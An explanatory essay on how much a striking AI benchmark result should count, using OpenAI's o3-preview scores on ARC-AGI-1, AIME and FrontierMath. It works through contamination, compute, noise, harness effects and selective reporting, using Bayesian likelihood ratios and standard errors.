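# How much a striking AI benchmark result should count: leaked questions, compute cost, noise and selective testing

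## Benchmark scores and the claims of December 2024

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new AI model named o3 in a livestream. OpenAI showed the model's scores on several tests, and it did far better than the company's earlier models on three of them: a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, a mathematics examination for strong high-school students called AIME, and a collection of very hard mathematics problems called FrontierMath. At the time, only safety researchers could apply to try the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) confirms that the o3 released in April 2025 was a different model. The December version is now called o3-preview.

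The scores were nearly all the evidence there was, and people drew large conclusions from them within hours. Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reported that some observers were already asking whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do what people can do. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, said it had not, though he called the model a big milestone. Critics had been saying for a month that AI progress was slowing down, and Goldman took the new scores to show that it had not yet hit its limits. It is harder to say how much anyone should have learned from the scores, because they can rise for reasons other than improved ability.

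### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A tester gives the model each task, checks its answer against a stored one and reports the percentage of correct answers. Each task counts for one percentage point in a set of 100 and 3.3 points in a set of 30.

A benchmark percentage depends partly on how many times the tester lets the model try, how the tester chooses among its answers when they disagree, and whether the model may use tools such as a programming language. A sample is one complete attempt at a task, and the number of samples alone can change the score considerably. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o3's predecessor o1, gives three scores for the same o1 model on the same 2024 AIME problems. The model averaged 74% with one sample per problem. It scored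 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 samples, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to rank 1,000 samples.

A headline jump is a large rise over the previous best score that a developer announces as a sign of new ability. The livestream included three.

### What a reasoning model does differently

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Until the autumn of 2024, the leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, mostly began answering immediately unless the user asked them to show their working. A reasoning model first writes a long stretch of working, called its chain of thought, and then answers. The training was new. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of having it imitate examples, to make the working more useful. OpenAI says o1 learned this way to correct its own mistakes,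 break hard steps into simpler ones and switch approach when the current one was failing.

Reasoning before answering takes time. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reported in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that testing an early version of o1 on 400 public puzzles took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. In OpenAI's charts for o1, the AIME score rises by roughly equal amounts each time the computation per answer is multiplied by a constant factor. Developers of such models therefore often offer a setting called reasoning effort (low, medium, high), which controls how long the model works before it answers. ARC Prize concluded that once the amount of computation can vary, a model has no single score, because every score depends on how much computation the tester allowed.

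OpenAI had not disclosed how o3-preview worked. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought, guided by some kind of evaluator model. He labelled this speculation.

### ARC-AGI-1

Chollet introduced the puzzles in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He wanted to test how efficiently a person or a machine learns a new skill rather than how much skill it already has, since a developer can make a system skilled at a known task by giving it enough training data. So every puzzle has its own rule, and solving it requires no language and no knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry.

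A puzzle consists of about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, producing the whole output, including its height and width. Grids can have up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct. Chollet originally allowed three tries at each test grid; *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) puts the limit at two.

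The livestream, which is available as a machine transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, included two example puzzles. In the easy one, the solver fills an empty spot with a dark blue square. In the harder one, the solver counts the coloured cells inside each yellow square and draws a border of that width around the square. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said that no AI had yet solved the harder one. People find most of the puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that two people who took the private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

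The puzzles come in sets with different degrees of secrecy. Anyone can download the 400 training puzzles and the 400 public evaluation puzzles. A further 100 form the semi-private set, which ARC Prize has not published but has shown to outside companies' models during testing. The prize competition uses a fully private set. *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* explains that o3-preview could not be tested on this set because the model ran only over the internet on OpenAI's machines, not on the competition's servers. The main ARC scores for o3-preview are from the semi-private set.

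### AIME

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination is a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. It has two papers a year, each with 15 problems. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so marking is simple.

One of the easier problems from 2024 concerns a woman who walks nine kilometres every morning and stops for coffee. At her usual speed the outing takes four hours, including the stop. If she walks two kilometres an hour faster, it takes two hours and 24 minutes, with the same stop. The task is to find how many minutes it takes if she walks half a kilometre an hour faster than usual. The two totals differ by 1.6 hours, so her usual speed must be 2.5 kilometres an hour and the coffee stop 24 minutes. At three kilometres an hour the walk takes three hours, so the answer is 204. Later problems in each paper are much harder but have the same form.

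### FrontierMath

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes it as hundreds of original problems written and vetted by mathematicians, with a typical problem taking a researcher in the relevant field several hours and the hardest taking several days. Nearly all are unpublished. OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of the problem set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

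Marking is automatic here too. The model submits a short Python program that returns its answer, so the problems need definite answers that are hard to guess. In one of the sample problems that Epoch AI made public, the solver must find a polynomial *p* of degree 19 that meets several conditions and give its value at 19, a number with 25 digits. The main condition is that the curve *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*) splits into at least three pieces that are not all straight lines. The solver needs real knowledge of algebra to find the polynomial, but can then compute the value in a second.

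However, some FrontierMath problems are below research level. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who later wrote problems for the benchmark, places the first three of its difficulty tiers between advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate work. The fourth and hardest tier did not yet exist in December 2024.

### The scores and what they stood against

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-preview |
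|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set | 5% | 20.5% to 35%, depending on reasoning effort | 75.7% and 87.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% (one sample) | 74.4% (one sample), 83.3% (vote among 64) | 96.7% |
| FrontierMath | under 2% | under 2% | over 25% |

ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI test itself, at two levels of computation that OpenAI chose. The 75.7% score came from six samples per puzzle and the 87.5% score from 1,024, which cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. The scores on the public evaluation puzzles were higher, at 82.8% and 91.5%. The AIME and FrontierMath figures came from OpenAI alone.

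On stage, Kamradt compared the 87.5% with a human level of 85%, which is also the target score for the competition's prize but well below what the two human testers scored. o3-preview still failed some puzzles that people find simple. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) highlighted one where the solver only has to draw lines between blue squares and turn blue every rectangle that a line crosses.

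The size of the ARC jump depends heavily on the baseline. ARC Prize compared the result with GPT-4o's 5% and noted that language models had taken four years to get there from zero, but GPT-4o was by then two generations behind. o1 had scored higher, though its reported figures differ. The slide that Willison (2024) copied down in *Live blog* during the event showed 25%, 31% and 32% at the three effort levels, while the table in ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) has 20.5%, 31% and 35%. The early version of o1 scored 18% in ARC Prize's September test but 13% on the slide. These differences, of up to five puzzles in a hundred, are too small to matter next to a score of 75.7%, but they give an idea of how much such scores can vary.

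A stronger alternative to the 5% baseline is the best previous result by any method. Two days before the livestream, ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that Jeremy Berman had reached 53.6% on the same semi-private set with a system built on top of an existing language model. The cheaper o3-preview run beat that score by 22 points, compared with 70 points over the 5% baseline. ARC Prize also noted that simple enumeration of candidate programs had reached up to 50% years before, and that a large combination of competition entries could score 81% on the fully private set. Berman's system and the competition entries were made for these puzzles, so someone who wants to know what a general-purpose language model can do should start from o1. For the question of whether machines could do the puzzles at all, the baseline should be 53.6% or higher, which makes the o3-preview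 result less surprising.

The size of the AIME gain also depends on how the models were sampled. The new model scored 96.7%, or 29 problems out of 30, and the OpenAI presenter said that it often missed just one question. The slide compared this with 83.3% for o1 and 56.7% for o1's early version. In OpenAI's September table, those are the two models' scores when answers are chosen by vote among 64 samples. With one sample, they scored 74.4% and 44.6%. Willison's description of the slide doesn't give the sampling method for the 96.7%. The gain over o1 was about 13 points if that score also came from a vote, and about 22 if it came from a single sample.

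The FrontierMath result left the least room for argument over baselines, because every earlier model had scored close to zero. The presenter said o3 scored "over 25%" using "aggressive" test-time compute settings, which he did not specify. Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models* gives the figure as 25.2%. *Calabi-Yau at 50* recalls that when the benchmark launched, the mathematicians involved felt the problems would stay out of reach for years and that no machine would score above 5%.

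### Five other explanations

ARC Prize called the ARC result a genuine breakthrough and denied that brute computing power could account for it. Others had a different worry. A thread quoted in *o3 oh my* conceded that scores this strong might make a reader fear leaked test questions, and answered that ARC and FrontierMath, at least, were strongly guaranteed against leaks. Even if that is right, it deals with only one of the ways in which a score can rise without a matching rise in ability. There are five to consider, and each may call for a discount, that is, a reduction in the result's weight as evidence:

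- Contamination is the exposure of a model in training to the test questions, their answers or close copies of them. The 2024 AIME papers had been on the internet since early that year, and OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public ARC training puzzles.
- Inference compute is the computation spent when a model answers, as opposed to when it is trained, and more of it can lift the score of an unchanged model, as the votes among o1's samples did.
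- Noise is the part of a score that is due to chance, since a model may get a problem right on one run and wrong on the next, or may happen to meet a set of problems that suits it.
- The harness is the software around a model in a test, which sets its tools, its memory and how its answers are collected. OpenAI (2025) remarked of later AIME results, for instance, that access to a computer makes that examination meaningfully easier.
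- Selection is the choice of which tasks, settings and results to report, and it can make a model look better than a full set of results would.

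## How much a score should change a belief

A reader who suspects one of these five causes still has to decide how much to discount the score, from almost nothing to all of it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) recommends asking both how high any benchmark score is and how credible it is as evidence of ability. The reader can use probability theory to put a number on that credibility, even if the inputs are rough guesses.

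### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and a probability of 50% means odds of 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives several versions of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the odds version it is a single multiplication:

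odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a positive medical test, it is the share of ill people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. If 90% of ill people and 9% of healthy people test positive, a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by ten. If 90% of healthy people tested positive too, the ratio would be 1 and a positive result would leave the odds unchanged.

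Statisticians also call this ratio the Bayes factor. *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature* (Goodman and Greenland, 2007) gives the usual interpretation: a ratio above 20 is strong evidence, between 5 and 20 is moderate, and 3 to 5 is weak.

The rule separates disagreement about the starting odds (the priors) from disagreement about the strength of the evidence. Two people who held very different views of AI progress before December 2024 would start from different odds. They can still agree on how much more likely a given score is if the progress is real than if it isn't, and then they should both multiply their odds by the same number.

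### A jump with and without a possible artefact

In this invented example, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has made a large general gain in ability. If it has, the probability of a headline jump on a certain benchmark is 0.6, since even a real gain may not show up on that test. If it has not, the probability is 0.02, since a lucky run could still produce a jump. The developer then announces a jump. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.02, or 30, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 7.5 and the reader's belief in the gain rises from 20% to 88%.

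Now suppose there is also a 20% chance of an artefact, meaning some cause other than ability that can produce the jump, such as questions leaking into the training data. If an artefact is present, the probability of a jump is 0.6 whether or not the gain is real. If none is present, the probability of a jump without a real gain is still 0.02. The overall probability of a jump without a real gain is therefore 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.136. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.6/0.136, or 4.4, and the reader's belief rises only to 52%.

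It may be easier to see this with 1,000 imaginary model launches that fit the same assumptions:

| | Jump | No jump | All launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| No gain, artefact present | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| No gain, no artefact | 13 | 627 | 640 |
| Total | 229 | 771 | 1,000 |

Of the 229 launches with a jump, 120 (52%) involve a real gain. Without the artefact, there would have been 120 real jumps and only 16 false ones.

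The possibility of an artefact weakens the evidence only by making the jump more likely when there is no real gain. The score is the same, and a real gain predicts the jump exactly as well as before. Even if the chance of an artefact were 5% instead of 20%, the ratio would be 12 and belief would reach only 75%. A result that luck almost never produces would be very strong evidence if luck were the only other explanation, so even a small chance of another cause weakens it a lot.

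The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed an extreme case in the chapter *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012). In the early 1940s the parapsychologist Samuel Soal had a Mrs Stewart guess which of five animal cards another person had picked. According to *miracles and why not to believe them*, she was right 9,410 times in 37,100 tries, where guessing would give about 7,420. Luck cannot plausibly explain a surplus of nearly 2,000. Jaynes was still not convinced of telepathy, because he had thought deception more likely from the start and the experiment did nothing to rule it out. More sensational figures therefore made him believe more strongly in deception.

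Benchmark jumps warrant less suspicion than that, because a real gain in ability is not absurd to begin with. In the invented example, the gain and the artefact each start at 20%, and the jump raises both to 52%. (Both can be true at once, so the two figures can add up to more than 100%.) It is therefore reasonable to suspect a leak more strongly after a striking score than before it, but the calculation already includes that extra suspicion. A reader who raises the chance of an artefact from 20% to 52% because of the jump, then runs the calculation again with the higher figure, has counted the jump twice.

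### If no jump had come

If the developer had reported no jump, the reader's belief should have fallen from 20% to about 10%, because 80 of the 771 such launches in the table had a real gain. Before the announcement, the reader should expect a jump with a probability of about 23% and no jump with a probability of about 77%. Weighted by those probabilities, the two possible beliefs average 0.23 × 52% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 20%, which is the starting belief.

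This holds for any numbers. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the principle its name. The belief a person expects to hold after seeing the evidence, averaged over the possible outcomes, must equal the belief they hold now. If one outcome would raise the belief, another must lower it. The rise and fall can differ in size, because a small chance of a large rise can balance a large chance of a small fall, as it does here.

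Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. A bad life was treated as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but so was a good one, because witches were thought to feign virtue. Someone who dismisses every high benchmark score as a leak and takes every low one as proof that the models cannot reason makes the same mistake. So does an enthusiast who counts high scores as progress and blames low ones on the test.

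The principle also means that a reader who takes a jump less seriously because of possible leaks must take the absence of a jump a little less seriously too. Without the artefact, a jump would have raised belief to 88% and its absence would have lowered it to 9%. With the artefact, a jump raises belief to 52% and its absence lowers it to 10%.

### Setting the discount and lifting it

A reader should therefore settle the discount before seeing the score, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the chance of an artefact that gives the preferred answer. To keep belief down at 25% after the jump, for instance, a sceptic would need to put that chance at about 74%. The sceptic may have good grounds for that figure, but they should have applied the day before the announcement too. New facts about how the developer ran the test, however, can change the figure at any time. Reynolds (2026), in *When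 Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, similarly asks evaluators to write down the exact claim, the differences that could defeat it, and what evidence would bear on each, before they open the final set of reserved test cases.

Some of the inputs can come from data. To estimate the role of luck, the tester can calculate a standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which only 16% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For leaks, *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) applies Bayes' rule to contamination, with a prior of 50%, chosen to be neutral. That is sensible for a detector that has to treat all models alike, but a reader who knows whether the questions were on the internet before the model's training should use that information instead.

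The same standard must apply to unwelcome results. Faulty test software or low reasoning effort can hide a model's ability. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a fault that prevents any jump, and no chance of a leak. A flat score then lowers belief from 20% to 12%, instead of to the 9% that a sound test would give. The correction is small in this example only because a flat score was likely anyway.

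A reader should also remove a discount once the reason for it is gone. Suppose an independent tester writes new questions of the same kind, which cannot have leaked, and the jump appears again. If the reader replaces the old test with the new one, the likelihood ratio returns to 30 and belief to 88%. If the jump disappears on the new questions, belief drops to 9%. If someone proves the leak but nobody runs a new test, the jump was equally likely with and without the gain, so its ratio is 1 and belief returns to 20%. Proof of a leak only cancels the evidence that the model has the ability. It doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, though people often treat it as if it did.

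Re-tests matter a great deal in fields with many false alarms. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) shows that replication raises the probability that a finding is true. It cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times held up consistently.

The kind of re-test also matters. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann analyse a close relative of the artefact model. Their instrument is either fully reliable or no better than a randomiser, and the experimenter does not know which. After one positive report, the experimenter can repeat the measurement with the same instrument or use a second, independent one. A second positive report from the same instrument has one advantage, since a randomiser would probably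 not give the same answer twice. By their formula, the independent instrument is still the better choice whenever each instrument is more likely than not to be reliable.

The case for independence is even stronger when questions have leaked. Repeating the same test can rule out luck, because a randomiser will eventually show itself to be one, but it can't rule out a leak, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score every time.

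### The bias term in Ioannidis's model

Medical researchers had this argument two decades earlier. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, the epidemiologist Ioannidis (2005) examined how often a published finding is true, counting as a finding any relationship that passes a test of statistical significance. By the usual convention, when there is no relationship, chance produces a pass 5% of the time. The probability of a pass when there is a relationship is the study's power.

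To this he added a bias term, *u*. It is the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but that researchers report as findings anyway, because they dropped some patients, redefined the disease, searched through subgroups or published only the best results. The likelihood ratio of a reported finding then becomes:

[power + *u* × (1 − power)] / [0.05 + *u* × 0.95]

His example is a search through 100,000 gene variants for links to schizophrenia. About ten of the variants have a real link, so the prior for any one of them is 1 in 10,000. With a power of 60% and no bias, the ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12, and a variant that passes has a probability of 12 in 10,000. With *u* at 10% the ratio is 0.64/0.145, and the probability only 4.4 in 10,000. The ratio happens to be the same 4.4 as in the invented benchmark example, and it falls for the same reason. The bias nearly triples the rate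 of false findings, from 0.05 to 0.145, but hardly changes the rate of true ones. (It raises that rate slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64, because bias also rescues some real relationships that the study would have missed.)

Ioannidis expected more bias where researchers have more freedom in design and analysis, and where they have money or reputation at stake. He gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field where methods are unsettled and researchers report only the "best" results.

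The main published objection came from the statisticians Goodman and Greenland. They agreed that false findings were more common than many readers suspected, but denied that Ioannidis had proved the claim in his title. By their calculation, a study with 80% power has a ratio of 16 without bias, 5.7 with *u* at 10% and 2.6 with *u* at 30%. Even if researchers demanded overwhelming statistical evidence, a study with 95% power and 30% bias could not exceed a ratio of 3.2. They argued that with such a term in the model, no study could surprise or convince anyone, and unlikely hypotheses stay unlikely by assumption. They also objected that the model treats every significant result alike, whether it passed barely or by a huge margin.

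They also complained that *u* combines practices that do different kinds of harm. In their example, a trial of a heart drug finds no significant effect on deaths but a strong effect on heart function. The researchers might play down the result on deaths, leave it out, or falsify it. The first two leave the evidence about heart function intact, and only the third creates false evidence that the drug saves lives.

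In a reply with the same main title, Ioannidis (2007) denied claiming that no study could be convincing, and pointed out that the credibility of findings in his own examples ranged from 0.1% to 85%. He added that, under the formula, even a perfectly accurate study cannot make a finding more likely true than false unless *u* is smaller than the prior odds.

Both sides can help a reader interpret benchmark scores. Ioannidis is right that precision cannot make up for bias. In the invented example, a test so large that luck could never produce a jump would raise belief from 52% to only 56%, whereas ruling out the artefact would raise it to 88%. The tester should therefore deal with the leak before adding more questions.

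Goodman and Greenland's objections are reasons not to discount every striking result by the same amount. The size of a jump matters, because a leak of a few questions might add five points to a score but could hardly add fifty. The kind of artefact matters too. Leaked answers distort the score itself, while publishing only the best result out of ten benchmarks leaves that score accurate but makes it poor evidence of a general gain. The objections are also reasons not to count one fault twice. A reader who starts from a low prior because developers exaggerate should not then discount the result again, as a possible artefact, for the same exaggeration.

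### Three hypotheses behind one score

So far there has been one hypothesis, a large general gain. A real announcement makes people think of several, and the same score can support them to very different degrees. At least three are in play with o3-preview:

- Some system can solve these tasks, at whatever price.
- A released product can solve them.
- The ability carries over to unfamiliar tasks.

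Heavy spending on each answer is a serious artefact when the claim is about a released product, because a developer can spend more on a demonstration than any customer would pay. It is not an artefact when the claim is that some system can solve the tasks at any price, so the two claims need separate treatment. If the 20% in the invented example were the chance that extreme spending alone produced the jump, the ratio would fall to 4.4 for the product claim but stay at 30 for the other. The product claim must also start from a lower prior, since any product that can solve the tasks is itself a system that can. Because of its cost, o3-preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is much better evidence about what was possible in December 2024 than about what anyone could soon buy.

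Reynolds describes how people slide from one claim to the next. A model scores well on a broad set of tests, evaluators take the score as evidence of general reasoning, and a firm expects a product built on the model to do professional work. Each step needs its own evidence, and even two well-supported steps cannot be combined if the system or the task changes between them. For example, sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content) because of how they had built them. When researchers tested such tools, they found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

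The claim about unfamiliar tasks is the hardest to support with a score. Reynolds borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show why. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and, equally well, the hypothesis that emeralds first examined after some future date will be blue. High marks in law, mathematics and coding likewise fit both a general ability and a set of narrower skills that depend on familiar formats or on overlap with the training data. If both hypotheses predict the marks equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and more questions of the same kind won't change it.

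A higher score may also reflect a mix of general and narrow ability. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), which found contamination in the training data of the open model Olmo 3, concludes that benchmark gains are partly shallow but not illusory. To separate general ability from narrow ability, a tester needs tasks on which the two should lead to different scores. A model that has learned the common transformations in ARC puzzles would do as well on puzzles that reuse them as a model that can work out any new rule, so only puzzles with new kinds of rule would tell the two models apart.

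## Repeated runs and small tests

Chance is the easiest of the five causes to measure, because a tester can estimate much of it, though not all, by running the same test again. With different luck, the people who wrote the test might have picked slightly harder problems (question noise). The model might have given worse answers to some of them, since it chooses its words partly at random (sampling noise). The developer might have got a better or worse model from the same training recipe (training noise).

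### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions. People want to know how the model would do on the whole pool, and the score on the actual questions is only an estimate of that. If the model answers each question once and every answer is either right or wrong, the standard error is:

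SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the score as a fraction and *n* is the number of questions. For a model that scores 50% on 30 AIME problems, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, or about 9 points. For o3-preview's 75.7% on 100 ARC puzzles, it is √(0.757 × 0.243/100) = 0.043, or about 4.3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 32% to 68% for the AIME score and 67% to 84% for the ARC score. A tester needs four times as many questions to halve the standard error.

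The formula covers question noise and sampling noise together, but not training noise. It also assumes that the questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the standard error on DROP tripled.

### What averaging removes

Running a model many times on the same 30 problems and averaging the scores cancels out the luck of individual samples, but not the luck of which problems were chosen. If the 30 problems happen to suit the model, they suit it on every run, and the average stays too high.

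Miller works this through for a test whose questions are spread evenly from those the model always fails to those it always solves. One third of the variance (the square of the standard error) comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from sampling the model's answers. Two samples per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but two thirds is the most that extra samples can cut. On 30 problems, extra samples can lower the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.3 at best.

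Miller advises against lowering the temperature instead, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At zero temperature, the model always gets a true-or-false question right if it used to get it right 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to get it right 40% of the time. In his example, the sampling noise disappears, but the variance due to the choice of questions triples.

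Question noise doesn't matter if the claim is only about those particular questions, as with a driving test whose questions are published or a set of famous open problems, both examples from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). It matters a lot for a claim about mathematical ability. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, tested several models on AIME problems from 1983 to 2025 and found large differences between years, with most models doing much worse on the 1994 and 2025 problems. Leaks might have raised scores on older exams in general, but they can't explain why 1994 was hard.

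### Comparing two models on the same questions

If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had an easier exam. The gap is better evidence that the second model is stronger if both took the same exam. A tester can then subtract one model's result from the other's on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. The more the two models tend to get the same questions right and wrong, the smaller that standard error is. In Miller's example, where the correlation between the two models is 0.5, pairing the questions cuts the variance of the gap by a third.

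Pairing works best when combined with averaging. Wang considers two models that score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without either method, the models must differ by 11 points before the gap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both methods lowers it to between 2 and 4. Leaderboard readers usually can't do this calculation because it requires the results for each question.

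Small tests still can't reliably detect small gaps. Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of 3 points, even with pairing and no sampling noise. With 198 questions, the smallest gap a test can detect that reliably is 13.2 points with one sample per question and 7.5 points with ten.

### Which reasoning gains survived a re-test

After the release of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, many groups trained small models to reason and reported gains on mathematics tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked whether the gains were larger than the noise. They ran nine models 20 times each on every test, changing only the seed, the number that starts a computer's random choices. Six of the models had 1.5 billion parameters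 (the numbers that training adjusts) and three had 7 billion.

Scores varied between runs of the same model by up to 15 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and by up to 13 points on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another school competition. The paper calls these spreads standard deviations, but they look more like ranges. In its later, standardised tests, the nine models had standard deviations of 3.2 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024, compared with 0.2 to 1.4 points on the 500 problems of MATH-500. Hardware also affected scores, with one model's AIME result changing by up to 8 points between computing clusters.

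Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests as small as AIME. They followed this rule when they re-tested a larger group of published models under uniform conditions, but used three runs for the bigger tests. The table shows R1-Distill-1.5B, a small DeepSeek model, and seven models that other groups made from it by further reinforcement learning. Each entry is the average score in percent, with the standard deviation across runs.

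| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
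| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several tests, including AIME, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in those models or in STILL-3. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly, especially on AIME 2024, but the gains largely did not carry over to AIME 2025. Only DeepScaleR was clearly better across the tests.

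The verdict on STILL-3 may be a little harsh, because the standard deviations in the table describe single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. On that basis, STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, more than sampling noise would usually produce. Its gain on AIME 2025 was only 1.7 points, well within the noise, and more runs on the 2024 problems would not have revealed this.

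Other gains held up better. Several groups had applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-Math, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without first training it to follow instructions. Their models improved significantly, though often less than with Alibaba's own instruction training. Here too, AIME 2024 made the gains look larger. A model called LIMR rose from 20.7% to 30.7% on the 2024 problems but fell from 8.7% to 7.8% on the 2025 ones. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from the general Qwen2.5 model, did better, beating Alibaba's instruction-trained version on five of six tests.

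The most robust gains came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, in this case written by a stronger model. Fine-tuning raised the scores of OpenThinker's starting model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024, from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025 and from 77.1% to 88.3% on MATH-500. Noise can't explain improvements of that size on three different tests.

### Fifty runs, and larger tests

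Bigger models' scores are also noisy on small tests. Abdin and colleagues at Microsoft ran several models 50 times each on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored anywhere from 30% to 70%, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%. Their averages were 51.5% and 82.5%, so o3-mini was clearly better, but comparing one run of each could have shown them tied or 70 points apart.

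Two five-run averages for the same model could still differ by 5 to 10 points. This is about what one would expect from a standard deviation of 5.8 points per run. The gap between two such averages then has a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so a gap of 5 points is unremarkable, though a gap of 10 is rare.

On Omni-MATH, which has more than 4,000 problems, the standard deviation across runs was below 1 point for every model that Abdin and colleagues ran repeatedly, except o3-mini at 5.1. Measurements from 2026 also show less noise on larger tests. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-language models, reports results from running each model three times on each test. The standard deviation averaged 3.1 points on a test with 100 questions and 0.2 points or less on the large tests, some of which had over 10,000. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation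 for Reasoning Language Models*, pooled four mathematics competitions into a 120-problem test and took eight samples per problem. When they repeated the whole evaluation three times for each of two models, the averages moved by only about 1.4 points.

Scores for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, can still be noisy on a fairly large test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at zero temperature. An improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore be noise. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain on this benchmark takes about nine runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36.

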